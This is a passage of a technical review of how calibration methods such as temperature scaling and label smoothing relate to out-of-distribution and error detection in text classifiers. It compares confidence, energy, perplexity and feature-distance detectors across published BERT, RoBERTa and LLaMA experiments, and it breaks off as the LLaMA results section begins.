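$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-g_i/T}}$$

Changing the temperature changes how much each gap between scores counts, which can reorder the inputs. Suppose a classifier sorts patents into physics, electricity and textiles. A patent for an electronic sensor could belong to physics or electricity, so its top score is only 1 above the second-highest score but 15 above the score for textiles. A sentence from a newspaper fits none of the labels, and its top score is 2 above both of the others.

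| Temperature | Confidence, patent (gaps 1 and 15) | Confidence, newspaper sentence (gaps 2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

At temperature 1, a detector that flags low-confidence inputs would flag the patent before the newspaper sentence. Above about 1.44, it would flag the sentence first. Calibration can require temperatures this high, such as 2.91 for BERT on tweets.

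At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top label and the runner-up. At high temperatures, it depends on the average gap between the top label and all the others, which is 8 for the patent and 2 for the newspaper sentence. Raising the temperature helps here because the patent, which is the familiar input, has a close runner-up but a large average gap. If the patent had gaps of 2 and 2 and the newspaper sentence had gaps of 1 and 15, raising the temperature would make a correct ranking wrong.

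Calibration sets the temperature to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data, so any improvement in how confidence ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a side effect.

### RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight tasks

The rest of Jelenić and colleagues' results show how large this side effect is for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pre-trained model of similar size, on eight classification tasks and fitted the temperature on familiar validation data. The unfamiliar text came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied collection of sentences. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over five training runs.

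| Task | Labels | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, scaled | ELECTRA, plain | ELECTRA, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 71.69 | 71.64 | 73.84 | 73.58 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 74.55 | 74.41 | 78.17 | 78.20 |
| AG News | 4 | 73.57 | 75.38 | 76.80 | 78.31 |
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 96.20 | 96.74 | 97.26 | 98.20 |
| BigPatent | 9 | 70.15 | 86.01 | 78.56 | 84.69 |
| Amazon reviews | 12 | 89.06 | 92.25 | 87.74 | 90.35 |
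| Film genres | 15 | 75.02 | 84.30 | 73.83 | 78.47 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 77.49 | 82.87 | 76.45 | 80.75 |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference on the two-label tasks. On the other six tasks, it improved detection every time, by an average of 6.0 points for RoBERTa and 3.4 for ELECTRA. The gain didn't grow steadily with the number of labels, and the largest was on BigPatent, which has nine labels.

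Jelenić and colleagues also tested versions of BigPatent, Amazon reviews and film genres with only two of the original labels. RoBERTa's gain on BigPatent shrank from 15.9 points to 0.2, and no other gain was much above 0.1. This is good evidence that scaling helps by changing the order of the inputs, which it can do only when there are more than two labels.

RoBERTa's plain confidence was also a much better detector on the two-label version of BigPatent than on the full one (89.74% against 70.15%). Jelenić and colleagues suspect this is because fewer familiar texts are ambiguous when there are fewer labels. The electronic sensor, for example, is obviously a patent but gets low confidence because two labels suit it. Temperature scaling partly corrects for this.

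These are the clearest gains so far from applying a standard calibration method to text models and measuring detection by AUROC. But the improvement may have little to do with calibration itself. The same experiment included the *energy score*, which is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. It isn't a probability of being right, so it can't be well or badly calibrated. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the six tasks with more than two labels.

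| Detector | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Entropy of the unscaled probabilities | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Energy score | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Feature distance | 93.5 | 93.2 |

The energy score did slightly better than temperature scaling without calibrating anything. Both probably benefit from information in the raw scores that ordinary confidence mostly discards. The feature-distance detector, which doesn't use the raw scores, did far better than either.

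The gains from scaling were also much smaller when the unfamiliar text resembled the training data. Jelenić and colleagues trained the models on half of the 20 newsgroups and used the other half as new classes. Scaling raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 69.46% to 70.56% but lowered ELECTRA's from 63.17% to 62.45%.

### Temperatures that suit detection

If detection were the only aim, the temperature could be much higher than is good for calibration, though the evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a small change to each image. They found that raising the temperature improved detection, with little further gain above about 100, and they often used 1,000.

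At that temperature, confidence is useless as a probability. A classifier with ten labels whose top score is 20 above all the others would have a confidence of 10.2%. One of the networks that Liang and colleagues tested was right about 95% of the time on the ten-label dataset CIFAR-10, so its ECE would be around 85 points if all its confidences were close to that value. Yet detection of unfamiliar images is better at this temperature than at temperature 1.

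Liang and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation for high temperatures. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the top score and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. Confidence then rises and falls with

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)$$

Familiar images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their confidence. But when a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same $U_1$, the familiar one usually has a larger $U_2$, which lowers its confidence. The paper's example is a photograph of a dog, for which the score for "dog" is close to the score for "cat" but far above the one for "truck". The patent in the earlier example had the same pattern of small and large gaps. Raising $T$ makes the $U_2$ term negligible.

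The second part of ODIN shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. This usually raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With both parts, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from cropped images of another collection rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. When the threshold accepted 95% of the familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

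Liang and colleagues helped ODIN achieve this improvement by choosing the temperature and the size of the pixel shift using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, though they report that the choice of these images seemed unimportant. ODIN did little to improve detection of new classes from the same source. When they trained networks on 80 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by only 1.2 to 1.3 points.

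Temperatures fitted for calibration seem to help detection less on image and tabular data than they did with RoBERTa. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* reports in an appendix that calibration improved detection only marginally.

The direction of miscalibration may matter as well. Raising the temperature helped ODIN, but calibrating an underconfident model means lowering it, which could make detection worse. This inference is untested, but underconfident models do occur. Ao and colleagues found that most of the recent image transformers they tested were underconfident.

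### Label smoothing

Label smoothing cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG without noticeably widening the gap in mean confidence between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text that a detector could use. Image classifiers provide a more direct test. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained networks with different amounts of smoothing on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured ECE on familiar images and the AUROC for detecting images from other datasets.

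As label smoothing increased, ECE first fell and then rose, while detection got worse throughout. Better calibration therefore went with worse detection until ECE reached its minimum. With more smoothing than that, both got worse, and AUROC dropped sharply for the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing label smoothing with *outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on examples of unfamiliar data. Let $H(a, p)$ be the loss for predicting $p$ when the target is $a$, $q$ the correct label and $U$ the uniform distribution. The two losses are

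$$\text{outlier exposure:} \quad H(q, p_{\text{in}}) + \lambda H(U, p_{\text{out}})$$

$$\text{label smoothing:} \quad (1 - \alpha) H(q, p_{\text{in}}) + \alpha H(U, p_{\text{in}})$$

Outlier exposure applies the uniform target to unfamiliar inputs. Label smoothing applies the same target to familiar images, so in effect it trains the classifier to treat each one as slightly unfamiliar.

Label smoothing could hurt detection by limiting the gaps between raw scores. With ten labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each wrong one. The classifier matches this target exactly when the correct label's raw score is $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$ above each of the others. Smoothing penalises larger gaps, which ordinary training would keep rewarding. An unfamiliar image therefore needs gaps of only 4.5 to look as familiar as a perfectly learned training image.

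But targets below 100% don't have to harm detection. Lee and Cheon also used outlier exposure to train a "teacher" network, which improved its detection but raised its ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.85 to 4.07. They then trained a "student" on familiar images only, with the teacher's probabilities as part of the target. The student's ECE was 3.49, lower than the original network's, and in their tests students detected unfamiliar images about as well as their teachers. These targets were uneven across the wrong labels and carried over some of what the teacher had learned from outliers.

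In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) compare temperature scaling and label smoothing directly, again on images. They trained networks on the same three datasets and used confidence to detect images from others. The table includes their own method, which improves calibration by making the final layer learn more slowly than the rest of the network. Log loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so its lower log loss comes entirely from better-calibrated confidence.

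| Method | Log loss, SVHN | Log loss, CIFAR-10 | Log loss, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.98 | 94.78 | 83.97 | 71.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.78 | 95.33 | 85.09 | 73.23 |
| Label smoothing | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.58 | 80.58 | 72.17 | 74.35 |
| Slower final layer | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 96.60 | 87.00 | 68.50 |

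On SVHN and CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and label smoothing reduced log loss by similar amounts. But temperature scaling raised detection AUROC by about 1 point or less, while label smoothing lowered it by 12 to 14 points. The size of the reduction in log loss therefore did not predict which method would harm detection.

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing raised AUROC by 2.4 points, contrary to Lee and Cheon's finding that smoothing always hurts detection, although its results varied by about 3 points between training runs. Training the final layer more slowly gave by far the lowest log loss on this dataset but a lower AUROC than ordinary training.

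### Detecting errors on familiar data

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that popular calibration methods often make failure detection worse, even though calibration and failure detection both concern whether answers are right. They trained image classifiers with several of these methods and measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers on familiar images.

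On CIFAR-10, training on blended images (mixup) lowered one network's ECE from 4.14 to 2.97, but also lowered its AUROC for failure detection from 90.8% to 86.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already finds easy, lowered ECE more, to 1.60, and left AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. Label smoothing lowered AUROC the most, to 81.9% on this network and by 6 to 9 points on all four networks tested. On CIFAR-100, the drops from label smoothing were mostly smaller, at around 1 to 2 points.

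Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to lower confidence in correct answers. Mixup and label smoothing reduce overconfidence on average, which improves overall ECE, but the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more. Detection does not get worse at every threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, 44.8% of the wrong ones were also accepted after label smoothing, compared with 45.0% after ordinary training. The drop in AUROC must therefore come from other thresholds, probably stricter ones meant to keep only the most reliable answers.

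Temperature scaling barely changed failure detection in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Detection got slightly worse when they fitted the temperature on validation data, and it improved only negligibly even when they chose the best temperature using the test data.

Ao and colleagues replied that suitable calibration methods can help. They argue that a single temperature is too crude, because a classifier may be overconfident about some labels and underconfident about others. Their method gives each label its own temperature, based on the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for that label. Dividing each label's raw score by a different number can change the order of inputs even when there are only two labels, where ordinary temperature scaling can't.

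They tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, by removing the most uncertain answers and measuring accuracy on the rest. Both their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated network, and their method did best when they removed between 15% and 40% of the answers. The two methods also had the lowest expected calibration errors, 1.05 and 1.40, compared with 3.77 for the uncalibrated network.

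This doesn't show that calibration helps in general. Label smoothing and two other training methods also produced lower ECEs (between 1.86 and 3.07) than the uncalibrated network's, but none beat that network at failure detection. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate when Ao and colleagues kept all its answers, but not once they removed the most uncertain 5%. The two studies therefore agree about label smoothing and disagree mainly about temperature scaling. One reason may be that Ao and colleagues ranked answers by entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the labels, while Zhu and colleagues used only the largest probability.

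## Domain change, new classes and misleading cues

Most of the experiments described so far varied the model, but Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, varied the unfamiliar text. They tested one kind of classifier on text from new domains, text from new classes, and examples designed to mislead it. They call detection by confidence a "calibration method", although they measured accuracy and not calibration error.

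### Confidence and perplexity as detectors

Arora and colleagues compared two detectors. The first is the confidence of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the labelled examples of a task. The second uses GPT-2, a model of about the same size that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same texts without the labels, then used its *perplexity* as the detection score:

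$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 predicted the text about as well as guessing uniformly among 20 tokens at every step. Text unlike the fine-tuning data tends to have higher perplexity.

Dividing by $T$ matters a lot because every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so a detector that used the total would mostly measure length. When Arora and colleagues used long IMDB film reviews as the familiar data and the one- or two-sentence reviews of SST-2 as the unfamiliar data, total probability had an AUROC close to 0.

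Perplexity seems to measure familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that in OLMo, a language model with public pre-training data, a statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences occur in that data. But perplexity is computed without labels, so it can't be well or badly calibrated in the sense used here.

### Why an ideal classifier ignores the domain

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into those that bear on the label, $\phi_s$, and background features that don't, $\phi_b$. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" bear on the label, while "movie" is background. A book review might have the same words of praise but "book" instead of "movie".

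They assume that the two sets of features are independent, and that background features are equally common under every label, so $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of label $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s \mid y')\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y')} = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The background term cancels, so a classifier that had learned the true probabilities would be equally confident about the film review and the book review. The probability of the text itself, $p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, still contains the background term, so a change of domain can affect perplexity.

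They tested this in a simulation where the detectors used the true probabilities, so there were no errors from training. Each input had 200 features with random noise. In the version with new label features, 40 features averaged +1 under one label and −1 under the other, and the rest averaged 0. Confidence was generally the better detector when the label features changed, but it stayed at chance when only the background changed.

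A rough calculation for this setup shows why neither detector always wins. Suppose that 20 of the 40 label features lose their connection with the label and 20 background features acquire one. Confidence then has an AUROC of about 99%, and the probability of the input about 90%, because the latter also picks up noise from the 160 features that the classifier ignores. If every background feature instead shifts by half a unit, the probability of the input again reaches about 90%, while confidence stays at exactly 50%. (The figures for confidence assume exact arithmetic, since nearly all the confidences here are extremely close to 1.)

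The division is less clear in real texts, because whether a word bears on the label can depend on the domain. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot and a complaint about a car's brakes. Real classifiers also pick up some background features.

### New classes

To test detection of new classes, Arora and colleagues trained the models on some categories of a dataset and used the remaining categories as unfamiliar text. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

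| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 categories of HuffPost news | Other 36 categories | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| 4 categories of Wikipedia entries (DBPedia) | Other 10 categories | 88.8 | 75.4 |

Confidence was the better detector both times, as the theory predicts. News articles from one outlet have much the same style whatever their subject, so articles in different categories differ mostly in the features that determine the category. In a further test, Arora and colleagues began with the 40 most frequent news categories and moved them to the unfamiliar set ten at a time. Detection by confidence improved as more categories were moved.

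Two collections are weak evidence, though, and the detectors' ranking on DBPedia reverses under FAR95. Even there, perplexity flagged 78% of the familiar entries to catch 95% of the new ones.

To detect text from new classes, a classifier's confidence only has to be lower on that text than on familiar text. Calibration doesn't explain why this works, since a softmax classifier can't be calibrated on new classes.

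Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that better-calibrated models generally detect OOD inputs better. They count only the detection of new classes as OOD detection, but the text results they then cite are from Desai and Durrett, who tested calibration under domain change and didn't measure detection.

### Domain change

The tests of domain change used three collections of reviews labelled positive or negative, and three collections of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Each collection served as familiar data in some tests and unfamiliar data in others. The table orders the twelve pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data by how much accuracy changed. All figures are percentages.

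| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 94.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 98.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 84.8 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 95.5 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 96.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 98.2 | 93.2 | 61.8 | 86.6 |
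| MNLI | SNLI | 84.8 | 80.4 | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8 | 92.0 | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 95.5 | 95.4 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| RTE | MNLI | 75.1 | 77.3 | 55.5 | 81.4 |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1 | 82.0 | 45.1 | 81.2 |

(For IMDB to Yelp, the paper prints a familiar accuracy of 93.3, but the change it gives beside that figure implies 95.5.)

Perplexity was a better detector than confidence on every pair except MNLI to RTE. It was also better in all twenty comparisons between genres within MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where its AUROCs ranged from 60.6% to 92.7% and those for confidence ranged from 45.3% to 59.2%.

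The classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp's reviews of businesses. If it had been perfectly calibrated on both, its mean confidence would have equaled its accuracy, and so would have been 0.6 points higher on Yelp. A detector that flags low confidence would have had no average drop to detect. A confidence threshold that caught 95% of the Yelp reviews also flagged 83.0% of the film reviews, while a perplexity threshold that caught the same share flagged 5.2%.

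Arora and colleagues attribute the near-chance detection results to good calibration itself, because a well-calibrated model is also confident about unfamiliar text when its answers are correct.

### Confidence follows the loss of accuracy

If confidence responds to likely error and not to where a text comes from, it should detect unfamiliar text best where accuracy falls most. The twelve pairs fit this well. The rank correlation between the drop in accuracy and the AUROC of confidence is 0.83. It is 0.77 among the six pairs of review collections and 0.94 among the six pairs of sentence-pair collections, so it doesn't come merely from a difference between the two tasks. For perplexity, the correlation across all twelve pairs is only 0.20. (These are new calculations from the published table.)

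The MNLI genres provide a second test, with much smaller changes in accuracy. The same calculation for confidence gives 0.89 across their twenty comparisons. Accuracy rose in seven of the comparisons, and in six of those seven the AUROC was below 50%, which means the classifier tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar genre.

The comparisons aren't independent because they share classifiers and datasets, so the correlations are less certain than their size suggests. The loss of accuracy doesn't determine the AUROC either. Confidence was better at detecting SST-2 reviews after training on IMDB, where accuracy fell 6.3 points, than at detecting RTE examples after training on SNLI, where it fell 22.6 points. Perhaps a one-sentence SST-2 review gives the classifier less evidence than a long IMDB review, lowering its confidence even when it is right.

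A larger classifier can also differ from the ideal one. When Arora and colleagues replaced both models with larger versions, confidence came much closer to matching perplexity at separating Yelp from IMDB. They suspect that the larger RoBERTa had learned some background features.

### When the cues mislead

A domain change can also lower accuracy sharply without lowering confidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set, HANS, that has this effect on many models. They suspected that models trained on MNLI learn the shortcut of answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. MNLI's training data contains 2,158 examples that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. The shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The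 actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the HANS examples, but the rule always predicts that it does. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, ESIM, Decomposable Attention and SPINN, a model that uses the grammatical structure of sentences. All four were nearly always right when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every example in which the subject and object were swapped.

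In Arora and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa's confidence detected HANS with an AUROC of 55.0%, about as badly as it detected Yelp reviews, but for a different reason. High confidence on Yelp is justified because the answers are usually right. On HANS, T5 was overconfident in Chen and colleagues' tests, with a mean confidence 37 points above its accuracy. Calibrated confidence would have been much lower on HANS than on MNLI, which would probably have improved detection. Better calibration on the unfamiliar data could therefore help a detector on HANS but not on Yelp.

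Testing calibration on familiar data wouldn't reveal that a classifier relies on a misleading cue, because the cue usually predicts the right label there. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves, for a simplified model, that such a classifier can be highly confident about an input that has the cue but nothing else related to the labels.

Models with lower calibration error on familiar data might rely more on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, report this pattern for five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight tasks. They count a prediction as shortcut-based if at least one of the three words that most influenced it is among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label.

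BERT had the highest share of such predictions (67%) and the lowest ECE (0.11) when judging whether sentences are grammatical. But when classifying questions, it had both the highest share and the highest ECE (0.39). The measure also counts useful words as shortcuts, such as "awesome" in a sentiment task. And the ECEs of about 0.45 on SST-2 look implausible for models with about 90% accuracy. So this is weak evidence that good calibration goes with shortcuts, but ECE still can't rule them out.

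### Altered sentence pairs

Arora and colleagues also tried both detectors on six sets of altered or specially constructed sentence pairs from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which found that older models relied on word overlap and other shallow cues. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) measured accuracy on the same sets in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. They used a larger version of RoBERTa, which was right on 90.0% of ordinary MNLI examples.

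| Test set | What it contains | Accuracy, larger RoBERTa | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 59.0 | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Antonym | A word in one sentence replaced by its opposite | 63.9 | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 64.3 | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | 64.9 | 75.8 | 27.5 |
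| Spelling | One misspelt word | 85.3 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 87.5 | 51.6 | 19.6 |

On the first three sets, accuracy fell by 26 to 31 points, but confidence detected none of them with an AUROC above 62%. In the ordinary domain change from SNLI to MNLI, accuracy fell by only 12 points, yet the AUROC was 75.6%. The rank correlation between lost accuracy and detection is 0.31 across the six sets, much weaker than the 0.83 found for ordinary domains. However, six sets are very few, and the two studies used different sizes of RoBERTa.

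Spelling and length mismatch are more like Yelp than HANS because accuracy barely fell, so a detector that overlooks these changes does little harm. Aspillaga and colleagues were surprised by how little the models were affected by five repetitions of the phrase in the first sentence, when adding it once to the second lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about 26 points.

Some current models are much better calibrated on HANS than T5 was. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested small models that return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. Their calibration errors on HANS ranged from 3.0 to 18.9 points. Better calibration on HANS ought to make confidence a better detector of such examples, but Delaunay didn't test detection.

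### Where perplexity fails

Perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.3%. HANS sentences were generated from a few templates and look quite unlike MNLI. But perplexity did worse than chance on all six altered sets. Its AUROC on the antonym set was 4.5%, which means that a random antonym example was more predictable to GPT-2 than a random ordinary one about 95% of the time.

Repetition explains the worst results. In one antonym example, the first sentence says that a joint venture had justified itself by failure, and the second repeats it but ends with "success". GPT-2 can predict nearly all of the second sentence from the first. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector. They attribute the poor results on the negation and word-overlap sets to the small size of the change, since adding a few words leaves most of the text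 the same.

Careful human edits were hard for both detectors. In one collection, annotators reversed the sentiment of IMDB reviews with as few changes as possible. Confidence detected the edited reviews with an AUROC of 63.7%, and perplexity with 53.5%. Even a simple word-based classifier trained on both original and edited reviews reached only 77.5%, although the same method usually came close to 100% on ordinary domain changes.

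### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that such failures share a cause that no improvement to the score can remove. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one of its labels over the others, and feature-distance detectors measure whether its internal representation of the input is unusual, but neither establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution.

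A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can be confident about an aeroplane because nothing in its training rewards it for learning what separates animals from aeroplanes. Its confidence should be low for a photograph showing both a cat and a dog, which is familiar but fits either label. A detector that uses confidence would then flag this photograph as out-of-distribution and accept the aeroplane.

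Li and colleagues found both errors in image classifiers. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The AUROC for separating ordinary photographs that fit several labels from unfamiliar photographs was only around 60%. They also tested BART, a text model, after training it on MNLI. With a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI sentence pairs, it also accepted 95.6% of SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 82.6% of QNLI pairs.

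They go through the usual remedies and reject each as a general solution:

- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as the model sees more familiar data, and with unlimited data it would vanish. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
- **Adding a label for "anything else".** In their tests, this worked only for unfamiliar inputs that resembled the examples used in training.
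- **Training on outliers.** This improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy fell by more than 10 points on familiar kinds of object in altered or differently sourced images.

Estimating how probable the input is, as GPT-2 does, isn't a complete answer either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

$$p(\text{out} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x)}$$

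A model of familiar data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns higher anomaly scores to values further from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A very poor model, centred far to the left of all the data, assigns higher anomaly scores to higher values and reaches 92%. A better model of familiar data can therefore be a worse detector, as can a better calibrated classifier.

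One response is to estimate the numerator as well. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compares a text's probability under a fine-tuned language model with its probability under the original model. The original model was trained on many kinds of text, so it stands in for the unfamiliar distribution. Zhang reports that the ratio of the two probabilities works well for detecting new classes, other domains, spam and unfamiliar questions.

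Li and colleagues show that confidence isn't guaranteed to identify unfamiliar inputs, but it can still be useful. An AUROC of 88.8% on new DBPedia categories is informative, even if the classifier was trained for another purpose. Some failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a training class among the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues.

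### Unfamiliar origin or likely error

Others object to the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a detector should stop wrong answers before they do damage, wherever the inputs come from. Jaeger and colleagues make a similar case, but Guérin and colleagues also measured what a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would achieve.

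At the published accuracies, the classifier would get 62 of 1,000 SST-2 film reviews and 56 of 1,000 Yelp reviews wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would flag all the Yelp reviews and none of the film reviews. It would therefore catch only 56 of the 118 errors and reject 944 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues did the same calculation for image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the classifiers were wrong on every image the perfect detector flagged, but in most tests the detector missed more than 7% of all errors because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

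They add that nobody can say exactly how different data must be to count as unfamiliar. One of their classifiers correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary photographs, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. It is easier to say whether an answer is wrong, at least when the correct label is known.

Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that many users would rather have a model cope with images from another hospital than merely report that the hospital is new. Their criticism applies when the aim is to establish where an input came from, especially when its class is new. Guérin and colleagues assume instead that the aim is to prevent errors. On Yelp, confidence fails at identifying where a review came from, while perplexity fails at preventing errors because it flags reviews that the classifier labels correctly.

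Researchers still disagree about which domain changes a detector should flag. Lang and colleagues leave domain change to research on making models generalize. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes produce inputs a model should not be expected to handle, so the right response is to flag those inputs and discard the predictions. *OODBench* (2026) describes the field as gradually moving from finding new classes towards finding likely errors of any kind.

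Using confidence to detect likely errors also has a weakness, because it works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. On HANS confidence hardly fell. Perplexity would have triggered a warning there, even though it doesn't measure errors, but the same warning would be a nuisance on Yelp. An operator who sees only high confidence and high perplexity can't tell whether accuracy has fallen without labelling some of the new text.

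## LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters: confidence against feature distance

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. Larger language models learn from much more text, which could improve both their confidence estimates and their internal representations. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detection improves with size, using versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. The results show how much detection depends on which score is taken from the model. The paper didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the larger models were better calibrated.

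### Four scores from one model

LLaMA generates text and has no classifier attached. To get a confidence score, Liu and colleagues place the input in a short template that asks for an output, then measure how probable each class name is as the next piece of text. LLaMA splits some names into several tokens ("positive" becomes "posi" and "tive"), so they use only the first token of each name. If two names begin with the same token, they rename one, for example replacing "position" with "location". Confidence is the highest of the first-token probabilities.

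The template doesn't describe the task, so before fine-tuning, nothing in particular prompts LLaMA to follow a film review with "positive". Its confidence may therefore partly reflect how naturally a class name fits there. The second score, the energy score, uses the raw scores of the same first tokens.

The other two scores are feature distances. They use the model's internal representation $z$ of the text's last token. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far $z$ lies from the nearest class of familiar texts:

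$$D(z) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much familiar representations vary in each direction. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 in another. A text 10 units from the average in the first direction has a distance of 1. A text 5 units away in the second has a distance of 25, because familiar texts are almost never that far from the average in that direction.

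*Cosine distance* uses only the angle between $z$ and the representation of the most similar reference text.

Neither distance uses the model's probabilities, so temperature scaling could make LLaMA's calibration much better or worse without changing how well either distance detects unfamiliar text.

### Results before fine-tuning

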